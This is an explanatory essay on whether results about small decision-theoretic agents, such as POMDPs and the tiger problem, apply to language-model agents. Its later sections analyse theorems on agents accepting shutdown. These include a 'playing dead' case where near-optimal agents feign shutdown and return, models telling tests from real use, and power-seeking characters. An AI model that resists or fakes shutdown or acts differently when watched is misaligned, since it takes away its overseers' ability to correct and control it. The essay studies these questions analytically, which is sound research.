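# Do findings about small decision-theoretic agents hold for language-model agents?

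## Small formal agents, language-model agents, and what it means for a finding to carry over

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Much of the theory of agents comes from small formal models, which are simple enough that a researcher can compute the best possible behaviour exactly or prove something about it. In a gridworld, for example, the agent moves between the cells of a small map. A finite automaton moves between a fixed number of internal states as inputs arrive. The agents that software companies now sell are instead built around a large language model, a neural network that learned to predict text. A program carries out the model's output as commands and returns the results to the model.

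People nevertheless regularly reason from small models to language-model agents. They argue that a capable agent will keep an estimate of what it cannot see, take the action with the highest expected reward, or resist shutdown. The proof or experiment behind the argument often concerns a world with only a few dozen states. Whether the inference is justified depends on assumptions that the small model satisfies by design but a language model may not. From here on, a finding "carries over" if it also holds for language-model agents, and for the same reason as in the small model.

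### The partially observable Markov decision process

The small model that matters most here is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a model of an agent that acts on a world whose state it sees only through observations. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took the model over from operations research and introduced it with a robot in an office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. A POMDP has these parts:

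- a set of states, the ways the world can be;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a set of observations, with probabilities O(s′, a, o) of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), a number for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

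"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent's task is to collect as much discounted reward as it can on average. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting by γ gives the same expected total as leaving rewards undiscounted and ending the run after each step with probability 1 − γ.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has seen. A policy that used only the latest observation would make the robot do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike, so the robot needs some memory. It could store its whole history, but the history grows without end. The POMDP framework replaces it with a belief state, a probability distribution over the world's hidden states given the history of actions and observations. When the agent takes action a and observes o, it turns its old belief b into a new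 belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall chance of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

If the agent's model of the world is correct, the belief state contains everything in the past that bears on the future. The agent can throw the history away and lose nothing. What remains is to choose, and for that the agent needs the action value, the total future reward expected after taking a given action:

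Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(bₒ)

Here bₒ is the agent's belief after observation o, and V is the value of the best action at that belief. The first term is the immediate reward, averaged over the states the agent might be in, and the second accounts for later rewards. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q at every step.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which an agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. The agent receives a reward of +10 for opening the prize door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger goes behind a random door.

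At the start the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. Suppose it listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the update reduces to

0.85 × 0.5 ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second sound from the left gives

0.85 × 0.85 ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

If the agent's belief that the tiger is behind the left-hand door is 0.5, opening the right-hand door has an expected immediate payoff of −45. At 0.85 the expected payoff is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, and at 0.97 it is about +6.7. An agent that acted only on the most likely state would open the door after one sound, when it is probably right about the tiger but the expected payoff is still negative. To choose well, an agent also has to consider how uncertain it is.

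Action values explain why the agent should listen even though listening has an immediate payoff of −1. Suppose the agent has three steps left, no discount and a belief of 0.5. If it opens a door now, it expects −45. It then has two steps left and no idea where the tiger is, so it can do no better than listen twice, for a total of −47. If it listens twice first, it receives −2. The two sounds agree with probability 0.745, in which case opening the safer door has an expected payoff of about 6.7. Otherwise the belief returns to 0.5 and the agent listens once more for −1. The expected total is about +2.7. Listening has the higher action value because of what the agent can do afterwards, so the formalism needs no separate category for actions that gather information.

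For an agent with no fixed end to its run, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the optimal policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, then open the door on the side with fewer sounds. A small finite automaton can do this by counting, without ever computing a probability, and its behaviour is identical to that of an agent that updates a belief and compares action values.

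The rule also depends on the problem's parameters. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the optimal agent had to keep listening until it had heard five more sounds from one side than the other. At a lead of four, its belief is already about 0.92 and opening the door would earn about +1.5 on average, but the penalty for listening once more is small compared with a possible loss of 100.

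### What a language-model agent is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in terms of a residual stream, the vector passed from layer to layer at each token position. The vector starts as a code for the token, and each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Most of this work happens separately at each position, but attention heads copy information from the residual stream at one token to the stream at another, with weights that depend on the contents of both. In the language models discussed here, information can flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token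 in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

To test whether a language model has something like a belief state, researchers record activation vectors from its residual stream and fit a linear probe to them. The probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity, such as the agent's position, from those vectors.

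*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training a language model. First, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Developers then train it on example answers written by people. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce output that scored well. In the older form of reinforcement learning, the model writes one answer to one prompt, and the episode ends when that answer is scored. In the newer form, it acts over many steps, calling tools and reading the results, and the reward may arrive only when the task is done. Many models also learn to write a chain of thought, which is text that serves as reasoning before the answer or action.

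A loop turns such a model into an agent. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recorded a definition from a workshop at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". The model writes a command, a program executes it and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. In its advice to developers, Anthropic reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs this process, and uses "workflow" for those in which a programmer has fixed the order of steps.

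The loop has no state estimator. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the prompt for the company's coding agent grows with the conversation, up to the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. The model's memory is mainly this transcript. Zhang and colleagues still write the whole arrangement as a POMDP, as does *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), but a POMDP describes the agent's situation without specifying how the agent handles it. Kaelbling's robot has a belief state because its designers programmed one, whereas a language-model agent would have one only if training produced it.

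### Theorems, observations and training methods

The findings that people try to carry over come in three kinds, and they break in different places.

Some findings are theorems about optimal policies, such as the theorem that an optimal agent needs no memory beyond its belief state. Such a theorem covers every agent whose policy is optimal for the stated reward, whatever the agent is made of, and this generality appeals to people who worry about systems nobody has built yet. But a theorem about the best policy doesn't by itself apply to a policy that is merely good, and for a language-model agent in everyday use it may be unclear what reward the policy would be optimal for. The belief state is also sufficient for optimal play but not necessary, since the counting automaton in the tiger problem plays optimally without one.

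Other findings are observations of small trained agents. Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch, by reinforcement learning alone, on tasks that require memory. Across several such tasks, the transformers learned faster and more reliably than recurrent networks, the older design for handling sequences. The transformers' architecture is nearly the same as a language model's, and they process the agent's recent observations through attention, as a language model processes a transcript. But their last layer produces a value for each action, and the program executes the action with the highest value. A language model's last layer produces probabilities for tokens, and no part of its design holds an action value. So an observation such as "the agent's choice follows its value estimates"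 is true of the small agent by construction but is an open empirical question for the language model.

A training method can carry over to language models even if its effect on behaviour does not. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, raises the probability of actions that led to high reward and lowers the probability of those that led to low reward. Zhang and colleagues list it and its 2017 descendant, PPO (proximal policy optimization), among the basic algorithms for training language models today. The update requires a policy whose action probabilities depend smoothly on adjustable parameters, and a language model is such a policy. Researchers can therefore port the method, that is, rebuild it to work with a language model, without much argument about what goes on inside the network. But a method that made a gridworld agent indifferent to some outcome might teach a language model the same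 indifference, or only a habit confined to the training tasks.

### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the argument from a small model to a language-model agent has three premises:

1. The finding holds in the small model.
2. It holds there because of property P.
3. The language-model agent has P.

The finding carries over if all three premises are true and P is also enough to produce the finding outside the small model. The first premise is usually the safest because small models allow proofs and exact calculation, though an experiment on a handful of trained networks supports it less firmly than a theorem does.

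The second premise is difficult to establish because a small model has many properties at once, and the finding may rest on any of them. For example, the rule of waiting for a lead of two sounds fails when listening is only 65% reliable, even though the agent still updates its belief correctly and maximises expected reward. So P has to include the reliability of the sounds and the sizes of the payoffs, and few real tasks will share those. The broader finding, that an optimal agent gathers information when it is worth more than the reward given up to get it, still holds when the numbers change, so it is a much better candidate for carrying over. A finding needs to be broad enough not to fail for uninteresting reasons, but narrow enough that the original proof still supports it.

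*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on the third premise for one important P, that choice follows value. The experimenters ran three language models as agents on a five-by-five grid where they could see only the neighbouring cells. Using the part of the map revealed so far, the experimenters computed how far each possible move would leave the agent from the goal, and trained a linear probe to read these values off the network's activations. In 34% to 58% of the situations tested, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in under 2%. An agent like Esslinger's cannot fail this way, because its program executes whichever action has the highest value.

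This means premise 3 fails for these models, with two reservations. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may never use it as a value. The models were also fairly small open ones, released in 2024 and 2025, and a stronger agent might show a smaller gap.

A language model can also have a property in part. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, split an agent's decision into its belief about the state, its preferences over outcomes, and the mechanism that turns both into an action. They tested one language model on a fully visible grid and measured how much expected value it lost by not taking the best action under its own decoded belief. This loss fell from 0.47 to 0.27 after the model wrote out its reasoning. The measure is rough because they inferred the preferences from the model's choices,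 and the resulting value model predicted only 45% of actions in new situations after reasoning, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four moves. Still, the result suggests that whether the same network has a property may depend on whether it uses a chain of thought.

When premise 3 fails, the finding loses its support but may still be true. A language model might wait for two agreeing sounds at the tiger's doors because it has read about the tiger problem, without updating any belief. Its behaviour would match the small model's until someone changed the reliability of the sounds to 65% and the language model kept waiting for two. Checking the reason as well as the behaviour therefore requires experiments that vary the conditions P depends on.

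## How a language-model agent is written as a decision process

A researcher has to decide what counts as the state, the action, the reward and the policy before applying a result about decision processes to a language-model agent, such as a coding agent asked to fix a failing test. Researchers make these choices in different ways, and some results depend on them.

### States and actions

The smallest possible action is a single token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action appends one token to it. Transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness is in the policy. This works for a model that writes one answer to one prompt, but it is an unusual environment because the agent sees the whole state, every action has a known effect, and the agent can never return to a state it has left.

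After the model writes the last token of a tool command, the next state includes the tool's output, which the model did not write and may not be able to predict. *SeeUPO* (2026) therefore treats transitions in multi-turn tasks as non-deterministic. In this setting, many researchers prefer actions larger than a single token. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the state at each turn as the full history, including the latest tool output, and the action as the model's whole response. *Agent-R1* (2025) also uses the round of interaction as its unit. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists an option between a token and a whole response, in which an action is one step of reasoning.

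Once a model is trained, the choice of token or turn as the step doesn't affect its behaviour. The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and grouping tokens into larger steps leaves the distribution over texts unchanged, as *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) notes. But the choice does affect anything counted in steps, including discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten turns away keeps about 90% of its value if each turn is a step. If those ten turns contain 1,000 tokens and each token is a step, the reward keeps about 0.004%. Li and colleagues ran into this problem in training and had to leave the token-level version undiscounted, although 0.99 worked well per turn. A theorem about agents that discount heavily, or that shut down within 20 steps, therefore has no definite meaning for a language-model agent until someone specifies the length of a step.

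The choice between turn-level and token-level steps also affects the results of training. PPO relies on a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. Li and colleagues argue that a token-level critic has to handle two very different transitions, since the state sometimes grows by one token and sometimes by a whole page of tool output. They trained small open models on a simulated web shop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On Sokoban, their largest model reached an average reward of 3.74 with turn-level steps and 2.90 with token-level steps. In the web shop, the differences were only 0.01 to 0.03.

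None of these text-based states includes the files that the coding agent has not opened. A POMDP does include them, as part of a hidden world state. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the policy chooses from the history of observations and actions,

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

while the world changes out of sight. The two descriptions are compatible. The history is itself a state that the agent sees in full, and the unopened files then show up only as uncertainty about what text will come back. This works as long as the model receives the entire history. If the program drops old text to fit the context window, the remaining text may no longer be enough to predict what comes next.

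Formulations also differ in how they treat reasoning. Zhang and colleagues divide the agent's actions into text, which leaves the world unchanged, and structured actions such as tool calls, which fetch information or alter the world. In a token-level model, though, every token in a chain of thought is an action like any other. A standard POMDP also has a fixed action set, whereas in the system that Zhao and colleagues built, a language model writes new actions as Python functions and revises them after failures.

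### The goal and the policy

In the tiger problem, the reward function alone specifies the goal, but a language-model agent usually receives its goal as text. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) handles this by adding a set of instructions to the POMDP and making the reward depend on both the instruction and the state. During training, the goal therefore appears in both the prompt the model reads and the reward used to adjust its weights.

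In ordinary use, a language-model agent usually receives no reward. For example, nobody scores a coding agent when it fixes a customer's bug. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) accordingly limits the MDP and POMDP description mainly to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Anyone who wants to keep a reward function for an agent in use has to choose one, which could be the reward from training, the one the user would have written, or one inferred from the agent's behaviour.

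The policy is easier to pin down. Developers normally freeze the weights before release, so the function from text to token probabilities stays fixed even though the agent behaves differently as its transcript grows. For agents that keep learning, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, propose counting the changing weights as part of the state, which makes the policy fixed again. The price is high. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, so n such weights multiply the number of states by 65,536ⁿ. (The paper gives 16ⁿ, which looks like a slip.)

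### A decision process without a reward function

Gunter and colleagues want to know whether an agent that accepts shutdown in testing will still accept it in a slightly different setting. They use a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP in which the agent sees the state directly. Some states count as safe, for instance those in which the agent has shut down, and an agent that enters a safe state cannot leave. They write a language-model agent as follows:

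- A state has two parts: an embedding, meaning the activations of one layer of the model on its current input, and side information about the world that the model cannot see.
- An action is a token.
- The policy is the model itself. If L(x)(t) is the probability that the model emits token t on input x, then π(sₓ)(aₜ) = L(x)(t), where sₓ is the state for that input and aₜ the action of emitting t.
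- The transition function determines which input the model receives next.

The construction needs no reward function because the model already exists, so nobody has to derive its policy from an objective. It also handles hidden facts without a belief state, since the policy depends only on the embedding and not on the side information.

Gunter and colleagues use embeddings because the distance between them can be measured. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning should produce nearby vectors, so a slightly different setting corresponds to a small change in the vectors. However, the policy is a function of the embedding only if the embedding covers every token position, because later attention heads still read from earlier positions.

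### Near-optimal agents and "playing dead"

Gunter and colleagues prove one theorem for agents that are close to optimal and another for fixed policies such as language models. The first theorem does use a reward function. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected total reward, from every state, is less than ε below the best possible. Suppose that every ε-optimal policy in the test environment shuts down within N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment where no unsafe state closely resembles a safe one, every ε/2-optimal policy shuts down within N + 1 steps on average.

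They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, which counts two states as close if each action gives similar rewards in both and leads on to similar states:

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ { c_R |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c_T W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a)) }

P(s, a) is the distribution over next states. W measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one such distribution into the other. It uses d for the distances between states, because the similarity of two states depends on the similarity of the states after them. The weight c_R sets the importance of present rewards, and c_T sets the importance of what follows. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

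The condition about resemblance rules out a failure that Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". They start with an environment in which near-optimal agents shut down, and add an imitation of the shutdown state. One action there gives a tiny reward δ and, with probability δ, returns the agent to an ordinary state where it can get more reward. They then redirect every transition that led to shutdown to the imitation instead. If γ is 0.9, δ is 0.001 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the imitation is less than 0.01 away from real shutdown, and an agent that tries to leave waits 1,000 steps on average. Near-optimal agents now never shut down, even though the environment has hardly changed by this measure and δ can be arbitrarily small.

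Gunter and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive because the agent follows its old path, appears to be off for a long time and then returns. That description slightly overstates the example, since every route now leads to the imitation and the agent could not have chosen real shutdown under any policy. The example does show that a distance built from rewards and transitions can fail to distinguish "off" from "almost certainly off".

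The theorem also uses a weak notion of safety, in which an agent that resists shutdown for a while still counts as safe if it eventually shuts down. Giving every step a 1/N chance of shutdown makes any environment safe in this sense. Gunter and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever build near-optimal agents for real-world goals, though they consider near-optimality achievable in constrained settings such as chess.

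### A fixed policy in a changed environment

For language models Gunter and colleagues drop near-optimality and start from the probability that a particular policy eventually reaches a safe state. Developers could estimate this by running the agent many times. The theorem limits how fast that probability can fall as the environment changes. It requires the policy to be smooth: b is an upper limit on how much the token probabilities change per unit of movement in the embedding. The size of a change to the environment is

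‖δM‖ = ½ |S| b ‖δS‖ + ‖δT‖

where |S| is the number of states, ‖δS‖ is the distance the embeddings move, added up over all states, and ‖δT‖ is the total change in the transition probabilities. If the change is small enough, the probability of shutdown falls by less than B × ‖δM‖, with

B = 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states).

The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach safety. It is close to 1 when the agent may take a long time to shut down. With a single safe state, λ = 0.9 gives B = 110, so a change of size 0.001 lowers the probability of shutdown by at most 0.11. With λ = 0.99, B is 10,100 and the limit for the same change is 10.1, which is no constraint because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

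The problem gets worse as the number of states grows. If a million states each move by one millionth, ‖δS‖ is 1 and the first term is 500,000 × b. A language-model agent can encounter far more than a million different transcripts. Gunter and colleagues reply that developers don't have to list the states, because they can measure shutdown in a sandbox and calculate the slope of the policy from the network. That provides the starting probability and b, but the formula still includes |S|. They concede that the permitted changes may be too small to matter in practice.

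They also point out that the guarantee weakens as models improve. A more capable model is better at distinguishing a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two move further apart. Developers could at least measure this movement.

### Beliefs as states, and what they leave out

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the state, which is a problem for the near-optimal case. Gunter and colleagues use the standard solution, which they take from Kaelbling and colleagues: a belief MDP, which treats the agent's belief state as the state.

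In the tiger problem, the states of the belief MDP are the probabilities that the tiger is on the left. Listening moves the belief from 0.5 to either 0.85 or 0.15, with equal probability. It moves a belief of 0.85 to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. Each action's reward is its average over the belief, as before. The agent always knows its own belief, so the process is fully observed and theorems about MDPs apply to it. Beliefs can take any value between 0 and 1, but rounding them gives a finite number of states.

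The belief MDP leaves out uncertainty about the rules. The agent doesn't know where the tiger is, but it knows that there is exactly one tiger and that listening locates it correctly 85% of the time. Gunter and colleagues suggest making a copy of the world for each set of rules the agent considers possible. Uncertainty about the rules then becomes uncertainty about which copy the agent is in.

For example, suppose the agent thinks listening is equally likely to be 85% or 65% reliable. The world now has four states instead of two. After two sounds from the left, the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.89, compared with 0.97 if it were sure of the 85%. Opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of about −2.4, so the agent should keep listening, whereas an agent sure of the 85% would open the door.

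Ten unknown quantities with five possible values each require almost ten million copies of the world, and the belief MDP needs states for beliefs spread over all of them. Gunter and colleagues answer that most of these beliefs cannot arise from any possible history, and that hypotheses soon stop mattering once the evidence contradicts them. They accept that proving an agent near-optimal would still be extraordinarily difficult in all but the most constrained settings.

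A more basic difficulty is that the agent's hypotheses must include the true world. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so an agent whose hypotheses all contain one tiger will never conclude that there are two, however long it listens. For a coding agent on an unfamiliar system, nobody can list every hypothesis in advance. A language model may well mention a possibility that no designer listed, but an agent that does so is no longer updating a belief over a fixed set of states.

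### Why the description alone predicts nothing

An MDP can describe any fixed policy on a finite, fully observed set of states. Gunter and colleagues value this flexibility, but it also means that writing a language-model agent as an MDP shows almost nothing about the agent, because a program that emits random tokens can be written as an MDP equally well.

Assuming the agent is optimal doesn't narrow down its behavior if the reward can be anything. If every step pays the same reward c, every policy has the same discounted total reward, c ÷ (1 − γ). All policies are then optimal, including one that always resists shutdown and one that never does.

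One might object that a constant reward is a cheat, since it makes every policy tie. But there are also rewards that single out one policy. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that a language model is always optimal for some reward in the token-level model, if the agent also receives a bonus for randomness. It is easy to write down such a reward. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the model gives to token a in state s, and pay log π(a|s) for choosing a. Let the bonus be the entropy of the choice, a standard measure of randomness. A rival policy q then expects, in each state,

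Σₐ q(a|s) log π(a|s) − Σₐ q(a|s) log q(a|s).

This is 0 if q equals π and negative otherwise, so the model is the only optimal policy. But writing this reward down requires already knowing what the model does in every state, so saying that the model maximises it adds no information.

Predictions have to come from assumptions that some agents violate. The theorems of Gunter and colleagues assume either near-optimality for a known reward or a smooth policy with a measured rate of shutdown in a similar environment. Theorems on power-seeking add assumptions about which rewards an agent is likely to have. For a finding about small agents to carry over, it must rest on an assumption of this sort, not just on the fact that the agent can be written as a POMDP.

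### Acting out a character that seeks power

A policy is only a rule for producing actions, so the formalism does not distinguish an agent that pursues power from a text predictor that simulates a character who does. Gunter and colleagues think the distinction matters because a language model without extensive further training probably has no intentions of its own. They attribute any power-seeking in its output to the character it is simulating.

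They give two reasons to expect this to be less dangerous than power-seeking by a model inside a larger goal-directed system. First, the character imitates human power-seeking from the training data, which is not a new kind of threat. Second, the imitation only has to be realistic as text, so the character doesn't need to check that its inputs reflect reality. If the prompt contains hints that the setting is fictional, the most likely continuation is that the character tries to take power within the fiction.

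The argument about fiction does not fit current agents well. Gunter and colleagues make an exception for a wrapper that ties the text to reality, and an agent loop with working tools is such a wrapper. A command to copy files copies them even if the model wrote it in character. When the reward depends on whether tests really pass, reinforcement learning also favors policies that keep track of the actual files.

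It is harder to say whether this training gives an imitator aims of its own. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that it changes less than people assume. They examined GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples several answers to a question, scores each against the group's average, and gives every token in an answer the same credit. The state is just the text so far. Under these assumptions, they argue, writing an answer token by token amounts to a single choice among all possible answers, and the update closely resembles fine-tuning the model towards its own correct answers and away from its incorrect ones. On arithmetic and mathematics problems, this simpler procedure did about as well as GRPO. If they are right, the trained model is still an imitator, with its own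 correct answers as the examples.

Their evidence concerns single answers, but in an agent's run the environment responds between turns, so the agent makes a sequence of choices rather than one. The common adaptation of GRPO to agents still gives every token in a run the same credit. Imitating one's own successes also differs from imitating people, because the filter keeps whatever worked, including behaviour that no person would have written.

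Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, tested how far training can take agents beyond what the starting model could do. In their coding environment, the starting model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best ordinary reinforcement learning method reached a success rate of 64%. Their method, which has the model write and try out varied strategies, reached 73%, so the trained model must have learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

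This evidence suggests that much of what ordinary reinforcement learning produces in an agent was already within the original model's range, which includes the characters it can play. The character account is therefore still a plausible explanation of where an agent's behaviour in 2025 or 2026 comes from, but it is a poor reason to expect power-seeking to appear only in what the model writes and not in its actions. Neither group of researchers measured power-seeking. Researchers could test this more directly by putting the same agent in the same shutdown scenario under several personas and checking whether its response to shutdown changes.

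## How to test whether a finding carries over

Reasoning from a gridworld to a coding agent poses a problem similar to the one toxicologists face when they feed a suspected poison to rats to learn what it does to people. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel uses "the problem of extrapolation" for the problem of how to transfer a causal claim from a model to a target when we can't assume that the two are alike.

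### The extrapolator's circle

In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott explains why the usual answers fail. To show that rats are a suitable model for people, a researcher seems to need to know how the poison acts in people, but a researcher who knew that would not need the rats. Testing the finding directly in the target system does not solve the problem either, because researchers mostly use a model when they cannot run that test.

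Steel replies with a method he calls comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the causal chain in the model, identifies the stages where the target is most likely to differ, and compares the two only at those stages. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from moulds that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. The first phase of metabolism is similar in rats, mice and humans. In the second phase, mice break the poison down very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Rats are therefore the better model for people, and researchers could establish this without exposing anyone to the poison.

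A small formal agent forms a belief from its observations, uses that belief to assign values to actions, and chooses an action based on those values. A language-model agent certainly receives the observations, because they are in its transcript, but it may not form the belief or choose according to the values, because nobody programmed either step. Researchers can check these steps more easily than toxicologists can check whether animal results hold in humans, because they can run a language model thousands of times and record every activation. They still can't directly check models that nobody has trained yet, or behavior in situations too dangerous to set up.

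Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, supports Steel's approach but points out that different mechanisms can generate the same probability distributions. Counting and belief updating do so in the tiger problem. Steel's formal result is also limited. It supports the conclusion that a cause raises the chance of an effect in the target population, provided that the mechanism is unblocked in at least some members, but it does not give the size of the effect. By analogy, a shared mechanism might support the claim that an agent gathers more evidence when its sensors get worse, but not that it waits for exactly five sounds.

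### Checking a theorem's premises

If a finding is a theorem, a researcher can check each of its premises in the language-model agent. The researcher can check some by inspection, such as whether the policy is fixed, but has to measure others, such as the smoothness that Gunter's theorem on shutdown assumes.

If every premise of a theorem holds, its conclusion is certain even in situations nobody has tested, which no experiment can guarantee. But if a premise is only nearly true, the conclusion may fail, and most theorems don't specify how fast it degrades as the premises become less accurate. Gunter's "playing dead" example shows how abruptly it can fail.

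### Porting the environment and scoring against the oracle

A more direct test is to rewrite the small world as text, let a language model act in it, and compare its play with the best possible play, computed exactly. Researchers have tested language models this way on a task from automata theory.

Oracle scoring works best in units of lost reward. In the tiger problem with three steps left, an agent that opens a door immediately loses 49.7 points compared with the best play. An agent that listens once and then opens the safer door loses 11.2 at that second step. An agent that has heard two sounds from the same side and listens again on its last step loses 7.7. Only counting wrong actions would score these three mistakes equally. But lost reward measures the agent's competence only if the agent is pursuing the reward the oracle maximises.

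*Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) adapts a five-by-five gridworld for language-model agents. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has 50 moves to reach a cell with a reward. In the deterministic version, the reward is always in the top-right corner and the prompt gives its location. In the stochastic version, the reward is in a random cell and the agent has to search for it. The prompt includes the full history of visited cells. With some prompts the agent gives only an action, and with others it writes a plan first.

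The GPT and Gemini models reached the reward in 95% to 100% of episodes when it was known and fixed. When it was hidden, their success rate ranged from 27% to 86%, depending on the model and the prompt. Asking for a plan raised GPT-4's success rate from 70% to as much as 84% but lowered Gemini 1.0's from 68% to as little as 27%. Two small Gemma models got stuck in the first row or column and never reached the fixed reward.

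Sasso and colleagues compared these agents with trained reinforcement learning agents, which learned to search the grid systematically. The comparison did not include an oracle, but one is easy to compute. A path that sweeps back and forth visits all 25 cells in 24 moves, so perfect play always finds the reward with more than half the allowed moves left. The language models ran at temperature zero, which makes them almost always choose the most probable token. Without information about the reward's location, such an agent follows nearly the same path every time, so a success rate of 86% means the path covers roughly 21 or 22 of the 25 cells.

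The study also helps explain why the models had trouble with the hidden reward. Sasso and colleagues asked them to predict the result of each of the four moves from every cell. When the prompt spelled out the rules, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 got all 100 right, so their trouble probably came from the search and not from ignorance of how moves work. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the design is still useful.

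Adapting a task for a language model also changes it a little, so a difference in results might come from the task. The recurrent network that Sasso and colleagues trained had to remember where it had been, while the language models could read this in the prompt. Trott raises a similar worry about the aflatoxin evidence. Some of it compares human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, so a difference might come from the dish rather than the species.

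A language model may also recall the published solution to a well-known problem, such as the tiger problem. To guard against this, a researcher can rename everything in the problem but keep the probabilities and rewards, so that the oracle stays the same. If performance drops, the model was probably relying on the familiar words. The model may also recognize a problem by its unusual numbers, so it is safer to change those too and recompute the oracle. Researchers can then test the model in held-out environments, which they did not use while training the model or adjusting the prompt. These tests show whether good play depends on the details of the environments they did use.

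### Probes and their controls

An agent's good play in a ported world doesn't show how its network works internally. A linear probe can help, but its results can easily be misleading.

One problem is that a probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those. Random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word goes with which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task:

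| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. A control task for beliefs could assign each sequence of observations a random number instead of the correct probability.

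Control tasks have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that uses the language model itself. This probe scores 74.48% on random labels, although a different check had suggested that it learns little on its own. The paper questions Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe can learn random labels.

High selectivity also doesn't show that the probe has found the right property. In the tiger problem, an agent tends to be more certain after more sounds, so a probe for certainty might only detect how long the conversation has run. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of thought will help a model when copied into another run. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do better than guessing by detecting position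 alone. As a control, the experimenters shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes had higher AUROCs than the controls, by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had detected more than position.

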